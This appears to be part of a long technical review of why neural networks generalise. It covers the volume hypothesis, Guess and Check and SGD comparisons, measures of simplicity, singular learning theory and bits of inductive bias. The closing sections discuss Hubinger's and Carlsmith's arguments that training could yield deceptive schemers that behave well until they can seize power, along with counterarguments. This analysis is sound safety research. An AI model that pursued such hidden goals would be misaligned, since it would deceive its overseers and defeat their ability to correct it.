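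At σ_w = 1, the total prior probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the probability of each must fall roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so few of them that random networks nearly always computed complex functions. This can happen even if the probability of each function falls only slightly more slowly with complexity. If it fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together have 32 times the probability of those of complexity 50.

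The networks were then trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than networks with σ_w = 1, and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

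Changing σ_w changes the starting weights as well as the prior, so this comparison by itself cannot separate the effect of the prior from that of the search. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by predicting the results of training without simulating it. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 64 examples, this is 0.04 if ε is 0.05, but less than one in a million if ε is 0.2. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied it by the prior probability of that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of trained networks at both values of σ_w, for several targets and training-set sizes.

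This is good evidence that the prior matters on these tasks, but the prediction covers only groups of functions with the same complexity. Two learners can choose functions of the same complexity without choosing the same functions. On MNIST and CIFAR10, test error also rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, as the Boolean results would suggest. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihood term for systems that large, so these results show a similar pattern but do not confirm a prediction.

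### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because weights that generalise well make up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. The volume of a set of weights is its probability under the distribution of random weights. The hypothesis is weaker than the claim that P_SGD equals P_B, because it concerns only how well typical weights predict, not which functions they compute. It is also separate from the claim that SGD reaches weights in proportion to their volume.

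Chiang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis under this name in 2023 and tested it with "Guess and Check", which draws random weights until they classify every training example correctly. After adjusting for the size of the weights, random and SGD-trained networks with similar losses had similar test errors. They concluded that the architecture explains most of the generalisation and that SGD's own bias is secondary.

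Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to the starting weights. In one experiment they used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights uniform between −1 and 1 (as in Chiang and colleagues) | 83.6% |
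| SGD, standard starting scale | 96.3% |

With the larger starting weights, the network's outputs are so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as every label is correct. The gradients then nearly vanish, so training stalls while the decision boundary is still close to some examples. With starting weights at the standard scale, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from those examples.

This experiment also directly tests the random-network prior. In a ReLU network of this kind, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels. Rescaling a layer's uniform starting distribution therefore doesn't affect the prior over functions or the results of Guess and Check. But it changed SGD's accuracy by 12.7 points, so a single posterior cannot describe SGD at both scales.

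Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, which already fitted the training data. This further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. They conclude that the functions SGD tends to reach occupy only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data.

Even so, random sampling was 33 percentage points more accurate than the 50% expected by chance, and well-initialised SGD was a further 13.5 points more accurate. Calling SGD's contribution secondary is reasonable if the measure is accuracy, but misleading if it is errors, because random sampling makes more than four times as many errors as SGD.

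### Evidence from density estimates

Guess and Check is feasible only for very small data sets. A function chosen at random fits 32 binary labels with a probability of about one in four billion. Random networks usually do better, but the number of networks that must be sampled still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein therefore stopped at 32 examples on MNIST and 24 on CIFAR10.

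Physicists have methods for estimating volumes too small to find by guessing. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one to a small network that separated points on a spiral. Typical weights with no training errors had very high test accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, whose final version appeared in 2026, extended this approach to several tasks. They simulated the weights as moving particles and estimated how much of the space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. (In this literature, entropy is the logarithm of volume.)

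At low training loss, typical weights generally predicted at least as well as weights found by SGD. Their advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

These results support the claim that most well-fitting weights generalise. But if typical weights do better than the weights SGD finds, then SGD is not sampling in proportion to volume, and volume alone does not explain how well SGD does. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports that in networks that show grokking, gradient-based optimisers can get trapped at weights that fit the training data but fail on new inputs, and that typical weights have a larger advantage than in the earlier work.

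### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the two sets of results differ because Peleg and Hein used far fewer examples than Yang and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of intermediate size, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1, so the volume of a region is the number of weight settings it contains.

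To estimate these numbers, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings:

1. Flip a few weights and calculate the new training and test accuracy.
2. Compare the current estimates of how many settings have the old and the new pair of accuracies. Always accept a move to a rarer pair, and accept a move to a commoner pair with a probability equal to the ratio of the old count to the new.
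3. Raise the estimate for the pair where the walk now is, so that later moves avoid it.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, repeat with smaller adjustments.

Among settings with no training errors, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so random sampling would almost always give a test accuracy close to that peak. Pakman and colleagues compared the accuracy at the peak with that of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, using a version of Adam adapted to binary weights. The table gives the advantage of gradient descent in percentage points.

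| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in every row, although it grew between 300 and 600 for the deeper network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

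The trend is less clear in the ratio of the two methods' error rates. On MNIST with the base network, random sampling had an error of 71.5% at 30 examples, against 41.3% for gradient descent. At 600 examples, the errors were 25.0% and 11.5%, so the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. It also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Some of the narrowing in percentage points happens because both methods make fewer errors with more examples.

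The amount of data may not be the only reason these results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. Even with 600 examples, gradient descent did better in all six comparisons, whereas Yang and colleagues generally found typical weights to be at least as good as SGD's. The advantage of typical weights shrank as their networks got wider, so network size may also matter, as may the use of continuous instead of binary weights.

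### Width, depth and a provable gap

The studies also disagree about how the architecture affects random sampling. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study one model, matrix factorisation trained on measurements of a low-rank matrix. They prove that as the width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data. Earlier results show that gradient descent generalises well in such cases, so the optimiser is provably necessary here.

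The reason is again the central limit theorem. Each entry of the product is a sum over hidden units, so in a very wide model the entries behave like independent normal variables. Seeing some entries of the matrix then doesn't change the distribution of the others. The prior is still well defined, but it contains no information that connects the training data to the test data. The theorem covers activation functions with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh or no activation, but not the ReLU.

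Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for models with no activation function and suitably normalised weights, Guess and Check approaches perfect generalisation as the number of layers grows. Products of many random matrices tend to be close to rank one, so a deep model's prior favours low-rank matrices, which the task requires. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth.

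| Study | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse, down to chance | Better, up to near perfection |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Mixed |

In Zhang's spiral task, depth improved the accuracy of typical weights. This need not conflict with Peleg and Hein's conclusion, because depth helps only if the functions that deep random networks tend to compute suit the task. Peleg and Hein also limit their conclusion to small training sets and expect depth to help random sampling given enough data.

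### What small networks can show about large ones

Every method in this debate makes a compromise to keep the problem tractable. Guess and Check samples the true posterior of an ordinary network, but only for a few dozen examples. The Gaussian process handles 10,000 examples because it treats the network as infinitely wide. Wang–Landau sampling works on finite networks with more than a few dozen examples, but it was used on networks with binary weights, and some runs with 600 examples took more than three weeks.

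Binary weights change a network's prior over functions as well as the computation it requires. A continuous network can ignore an input by making its weight very small, whereas a binary network can only cancel that input against others. Training also differs, because it has to turn gradients into flips between −1 and +1. Pakman and colleagues say that they aim to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training.

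Results from small networks can still refute general claims. Peleg and Hein's experiment shows that the random-network prior does not determine what SGD learns, and Alexander and colleagues' theorem shows that good generalisation sometimes requires gradient descent. But we cannot infer from them how large the gap is in a model with billions of weights. In the small networks, the gap was still between 5 and 14 points at 600 examples, and the data do not show whether it would vanish, level off or grow again at a million.

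### The feature-learning objection

The main objection to extending the 2021 results to large networks is that they rely on the infinite-width approximation, which treats a network as a Gaussian process. In a Gaussian process, the covariance between the outputs for two inputs determines how much a label for one affects the prediction for the other. The architecture fixes these covariances before any data arrive. As in the kernel regime, the model can reweight its features but cannot learn new ones. Practical networks do learn features, so a close match between SGD and a Gaussian process may mean only that the tasks were easy enough to solve without feature learning. Peleg and Hein similarly object that the approximation does not apply to practical networks.

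Mingard and colleagues give a partial reply, arguing that width is not an important factor in why networks generalise at all. They base this on their Boolean experiments, which estimated the prior by sampling actual networks with hidden layers of 40 units. A Gaussian process calculation also closely matched the results of training these networks. They accept that SGD probably makes feature learning possible, and that this likely helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large data sets. They also accept that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases introduced by the optimiser.

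This concession does not undermine their first claim for the tasks they tested, but it removes the main reason for expecting the same of large models. The objection does not refute the volume hypothesis itself, because in a network of finite width, weights with useful features may fit the data more often than others. The exact posterior can therefore favour learned features even though the Gaussian process can't. Earlier studies that Mingard and colleagues cite differ on how much this matters. Comparisons based on Gaussian processes found that Bayesian and SGD-trained networks had similar accuracy, but one study that sampled finite networks found larger differences.

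Networks that compute the same function can also have different features. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic equally well, some by sampling typical weights and others by training with AdamW. Both groups then had to memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, which the study interprets as richer features. A Bayesian with a prior over functions would respond to the new data the same way in both cases, because only the probabilities of the functions enter Bayes' rule. A network's response also depends on which of the many possible weight settings it uses to compute the function.

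## Calling the bias simplicity, and predicting from it

Researchers most often summarise the inductive bias of neural networks as a tendency to learn simple functions. We can make predictions from this only once we know how to measure simplicity, and the common measures give conflicting results even in the two-weight example.

### Four measures and two functions

Compare the exact fits (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), which compute the functions x1 + 2·x2 and 2.5·x2. People who call one function simpler than another usually have one of these measures in mind:

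- the norm, or length, of the weights;
- smoothness, meaning how slowly the output changes as the input changes;
- Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function in a fixed programming language;
- the learning coefficient λ of singular learning theory, which describes how quickly the volume of weights that nearly compute the function shrinks as we demand a closer match.

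For a linear function, the steepest slope equals the length of the weight vector (w1, w2). No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the table below uses two toy languages instead. One lists the non-zero weights. The other has only addition and halving, so the first function takes two operations (x1 + x2 + x2) and the second function takes three.

If a function is the true one and the inputs vary in both directions, its λ is the exponent of ε in the volume of near matches. These are the weight settings whose average loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. With ordinary weights, each weight must lie within roughly ε^(1/2) of its true value, so the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/2) = ε¹, and λ is 1 for both functions. If each weight is instead written as a square, w = u², the excess loss near w1 = 0 grows as u1⁴, so u1 can be anywhere within roughly ε^(1/4) of zero.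 This lowers λ to 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 for (0, 2.5), while λ stays at 1 for (1, 2).

| Measure | (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) | Simpler function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of w | 5 | 6.25 | (1, 2) |
| Squared length of u, where w = u² | 3 | 2.5 | (0, 2.5) |
| Steepest slope | 2.24 | 2.5 | (1, 2) |
| Non-zero weights to list | 2 | 1 | (0, 2.5) |
| Additions and halvings | 2 | 3 | (1, 2) |
| λ with ordinary weights | 1 | 1 | tie |
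| λ with w = u² | 1 | 0.75 | (0, 2.5) |

Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all functions. But that constant can be larger than the difference in complexity between the two functions we want to compare.

### The argument that "simplicity" hides an assumption

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that the word makes explanations of deep learning look better supported than they are. Their argument has five steps:

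1. Classical learning theory proves that if a class of functions has low capacity (roughly, if it can fit few patterns of labels), training error is a good guide to error on new data for every function in the class.
2. Large networks can fit random labels, so their class has high capacity. They also fit their data perfectly, so they don't give up any fit in exchange for simplicity. The classical guarantees therefore don't cover them.
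3. Newer explanations say that training selects simple functions from among those that fit.
4. This kind of simplicity belongs to individual functions, and it depends on the language or parametrisation that describes them.
5. No known theorem connects the simplicity of individual functions to good predictions in the way that the classical theorems do for classes.

They conclude that the newer explanations assume, without argument, that the functions simple in the relevant language also suit the task.

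Noisy labels give a quick check of the second step. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible function has a 10% error rate on new data. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its error rate on new data is at least ten percentage points higher, however much data it is trained on. No theorem that guarantees a smaller difference can apply to it.

The fourth step matters because the classical theorems never required the functions to be simple. The margin for empirical risk minimisation would be the same if every function in the class were a huge table of arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that the capacity of the class matters, not the nature of its members.

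They consider several ways to justify the assumption. One is to say that the world is simple, but they find this too general to explain much. Another is to look at how people collect and organise data, which may put simple patterns within reach of a learner that tries many patterns quickly. A third is to defend the assumption one field at a time. They cite arguments that natural images have particular statistical regularities that networks exploit, and evidence that ReLU networks' preference for simplicity suits images but not tables of data. If the justification differs between fields, there may be no general principle that "simplicity" refers to.

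### The case for a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defends the kind of explanation that Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise. Wilson recommends combining a very flexible class of functions with a preference bias, or "soft" inductive bias. The main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty of γʲ·wⱼ² on wⱼ, the coefficient of xʲ, where γ is greater than one. If the data lie on a straight line, that line is the exact fit with the smallest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the model can still fit them by using the heavily penalised high-order terms.

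In a simulation with three target functions and various amounts of data, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty predicted as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and a 15th-order one without the penalty. So a model doesn't have to be a neural network to fit noise perfectly and still predict well on structured data.

Wilson's formal argument uses the bound in which a user divides a total weight of one among the candidate functions before seeing the data. Suppose that a function's weight is 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, the margin between its training error and its true error is at most about

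√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 8 percentage points for a file of 1,000 bits and 26 points for 10,000 bits. A network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each gets no useful guarantee unless it can be compressed enormously. Some networks can, and Wilson cites one with millions of weights whose error on CIFAR10 is bounded at 16.6%.

This theorem is about an individual function, so it seems to contradict the fifth step. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data also compress well in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem. The bound supports their reply because it holds for any weights fixed in advance. If the user had given half the total weight to one very complicated function, and training had happened to return it, the margin would be only 0.6 points.

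Wilson's bound still gives a guarantee for a network that turns out to be compressible, and the user need not assume that the world is simple. It doesn't explain why training finds a compressible network that fits the data. Wilson explains this with the volume hypothesis, adding that compressible solutions fill a larger share of the space in larger networks. Wilson cites the Guess and Check experiments of Chiang and colleagues, but how well their results matched SGD's depended on the starting scale.

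### Universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept much of the criticism of simplicity and propose a replacement. In their example, a learner must find a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic modulo 19. It sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two functions that fit are

f₁(x) = x

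f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

For the input 0, f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9. Most people prefer f₁, but they can't justify this just by saying that it belongs to a small class. It is one of the 361 functions of the form a·x + b, and f₂ is one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a·x + b. Learning theory supports choosing a small class but doesn't specify which one.

Any prior defines a code in which the most probable functions have the shortest descriptions, so every prior favours simplicity in some language. Calling a bias "simple" therefore doesn't justify it. Past experience can't justify it either, because choosing a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem and needs its own bias.

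Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring what is accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information the learner already has. A string is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve it. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough, but someone without access to the play would need the full text.

They build this idea into Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method whose prior covers all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. In their version, the programs can use everything available from the vantage point. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. They also cite preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate the method.

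There are two obstacles to using this as a description of trained networks. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* why no computable predictor can take its place, using an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, even though the sequence is computable. A network is also computable, so there are patterns of this kind that it can't learn.

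The other obstacle is predicting which function a network will return. Ebtekar and colleagues note that, depending on the programming language, Solomonoff's priors can give any probability distribution over sequences of a given finite length. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether a network will return f₁ or f₂ until someone specifies a programming language that matches the network. That would require describing the network's architecture and training, so universal induction doesn't replace the study of either.

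### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which includes a measure of complexity that does depend on the architecture. Episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), an interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, introduces the theory as one of Bayesian statistics, broad enough to cover deep networks.

In ordinary statistical models, each adjustable number adds 1/2 to λ. In a network, λ is lower because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged or almost unchanged. If two regions of weight space have the same minimum loss, the posterior probability of each after n examples is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With 10,000 examples, a region whose λ is lower by 1/4 is therefore about ten times as probable as the other, and as n grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the region with the lower λ.

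This is consistent with the fixed-odds property, which applies to two functions that predict the data equally well. The odds between regions change because each region contains many functions that fit slightly worse than its best one, and new data remove them faster from a region with a higher λ.

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) objects to using the theory to explain why networks predict well. Skalse points out that the bias of a Bayesian learner with weights comes from the prior on the weights and the map from weights to functions. The theory's main theorems hold for almost any prior and a wide range of maps, including maps that favour complicated functions. Skalse calls the resulting guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the predictions are guaranteed to be good only relative to the learner's own prior.

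Skalse's example was a polynomial of degree four in which the constant is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions that fit the same data point. Commenters doubted this, and the claim fails. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all have λ = 5/2. A finer term in the formula favours the constant function.

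The general point still holds in a different example, a model with one weight u that computes (1 + u³)·x⁴. The model computes x⁴ at u = 0, where the excess loss grows as u⁶ and λ is 1/6. It computes the zero function at u = −1, where λ is 1/2, so x⁴ is simpler than the zero function by this measure.

Murfet agreed in the comments on Skalse's post that such models exist, but said that λ was never meant to measure description length. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a program, whereas λ measures how much more information it takes to refine weights that are already almost right. A learner can need little information for this refinement even near a function that we find complicated.

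Patrick Forré, another mathematician, objected that λ does take the prior and the map into account, because calculating it requires both. He also cited Watanabe's theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected error after n examples, measured by how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones, approaches λ/n. In the two-weight model with w = u², λ/n is 0.0075 after 100 examples if the truth is (0, 2.5) and 0.01 if it is (1, 2).

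Both sides are right about these numbers. The theory shows how fast a given learner picks up each possible truth, but the theorems don't establish whether real tasks have truths with a low λ. Murfet accepted this in the same discussion. Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how models with too many weights can generalise at all, but had no deep answer to why neural networks in particular do. The summary of a later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, goes further and states that the theory explains why neural networks generalise.

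The theory differs from trained networks in two more ways. It describes the limit of infinite data, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data its errors may be very large for networks with many weights. It also describes Bayesian posteriors rather than gradient descent. Skalse thinks this isn't a serious problem because trained networks resemble posterior samples, while Murfet sees a wider gap. The experiments with random labels and different starting scales support Murfet's view.

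### Measuring bias as a number of bits

Another approach is to measure how much bias a task requires without describing what the bias favours. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, define this amount as

I = −log₂(probability that a randomly drawn hypothesis has a test error of at most ε)

The user chooses a distribution over hypotheses, usually one over functions already fitted to the training data. If one in eight of the hypotheses drawn from it predicts well enough, the task needs three bits of further bias.

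This choice changes the result in the OR and XOR example, where only those two functions remain after three training examples. If we draw them with equal probability, finding the true one takes one bit. If we draw from the posterior, which gives OR a probability of 5/6, finding OR takes 0.26 bits and finding XOR takes 2.6.

Boopathy and colleagues compared two distributions on four tasks. One was a Gaussian process with a very broad range of smooth functions. The other came from training a nine-layer network many times with different starting weights and data orders.

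| Task | Bits needed, Gaussian process | Bits needed, trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR10 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new characters from one example each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing neural networks at all provides far more bias than choosing a particular architecture. The difference between the columns is large enough to make this plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain. A requirement of 37.6 bits means that about one hypothesis in 200 billion succeeds, far too few to observe directly, so they fitted a curve to the test errors of the hypotheses they drew and extrapolated it. They also stopped the Gaussian process calculation early, so the functions it produced may not have fitted the training data exactly.

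The same method assigns bits to a trained model by setting ε to the model's error. On CIFAR10, DenseNet scored 7.2 bits, while AlexNet scored zero because random draws from the trained networks did better.

A number of bits can't show which functions a learner prefers, because two models with the same error get the same score even if they make entirely different mistakes. The networks in the last column were trained by gradient descent, so the baseline already includes the effects of the optimiser and the starting weights, and the method can't separate these from the effect of the architecture.

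### Predicting how trained AI systems will behave

Some arguments about AI safety depend on which functions training favours. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) concerns models that behave well in training only as a means to some other goal, which they would pursue once it was safe. During training, such a model behaves just like one with the intended goal, so Hubinger treats the question of which one training produces as a question of inductive bias. The same question arises for a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, which could have learned either colour or shape.

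Hubinger considers two scenarios. In the one with low path dependence, similar training runs all end at the simplest model that fits. Hubinger expects this to favour deception, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Hubinger cites grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for this scenario, and infers from the latter that the biases of deep learning are "mostly explained by just a Gaussian prior on the weights".

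This argument needs a prior or a fixed ranking of functions, and the evidence doesn't establish one. Agreement between runs is not enough, because matrix factorisation from very small initial weights gives almost the same answer for every seed, yet its bias acts in stages rather than by comparing finished solutions. The timing of grokking depends on the scale of the initial weights and on the penalty. Mingard and colleagues matched trained networks to a posterior only on small classification tasks.

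Even if large networks had such a prior, we would still need to know how it ranks a deceptive model against an honest one. A goal that is short to state in English may take many or few weights to represent. In the two-weight example, replacing w with u² was enough to reverse the ranking by norm.

With high path dependence, the order of events in training matters, and Hubinger compares the paths training could take instead of the models it could end with. Early in training, a model learns rough proxies for its objective. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin that is always at the right edge of the screen may learn only to move right. The model also learns about the world, and eventually about how its own training works. Hubinger argues that improving the proxies brings diminishing returns, so the model will probably understand its training before its proxies are perfect.

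From that point, the model can do better in training by using its information about the objective. It can adopt the objective as its own goal, which requires many small corrections until the goal matches the objective exactly. It can also keep a different goal and pursue the objective as a means to it. Hubinger considers this second, deceptive route easier because it avoids most of those corrections.

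The argument depends on what a model learns first and how much each change improves its performance, and none of its premises requires a prior. Researchers could check both factors by examining a model at several points in training. But the argument also assumes that training requires the model to fully understand the objective, and it compares only one route to each kind of model. Hubinger acknowledges that a proper analysis would add up the probabilities of all the routes.

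The evidence for high path dependence is also indirect. Hubinger cites language models that were fine-tuned on the same data but generalised very differently. But differences between runs are also compatible with a prior, as in the two-weight model with random starting weights. To show that the path matters, one would have to change an early stage of training and find that the final model changes in a way that its starting distribution doesn't predict.

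### Counting possible goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines similar arguments about "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One is a counting argument that training seems more likely to produce a schemer because many goals could motivate a model to scheme, while relatively few would lead it to behave well for the intended reasons.

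A strict version of this argument assumes a uniform prior over goals, so that training is equally likely to select any goal compatible with good performance. The resulting probability of a schemer depends on how we divide up the goals. If we treat each goal as one possibility, schemers may vastly outnumber non-schemers, but if we treat "schemer" and "non-schemer" as one possibility each, the odds are even. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser argument that scheming deserves substantial probability unless we have some reason to rule it out, because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. This argument doesn't require an exact prior, but it doesn't yield a definite probability either.

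Carlsmith also discusses the argument that training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. Like Hubinger's low-path argument, this needs a prior-like bias towards simple goals. Carlsmith doubts that the effect is large. A capable model already represents the concepts needed for its intended goal, so a simpler goal may save very little. A schemer must also use computation to work out how to behave in training, which could make training less likely to favour it.

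Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed, yet trained networks often succeed. Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a network contains a separate goal, which training selects from a list of possibilities.

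Their comparison refutes any argument that treats all functions that fit as equally likely. One could respond by counting weights instead of functions, since a few functions may take up most of the volume of weights that fit. But one would also have to assume that schemers take up more of this volume than other models, and that training selects models roughly in proportion to volume. Nobody has measured the volume for schemers, and Peleg and Hein's experiments are evidence that SGD does not select in proportion to volume.

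The reply doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Networks generalise well on images because their bias happens to suit images, and test data can confirm this. But a schemer and an honest model would give the same answers on ordinary test data, so good test results for existing networks are not evidence about which of the two training is more likely to produce.
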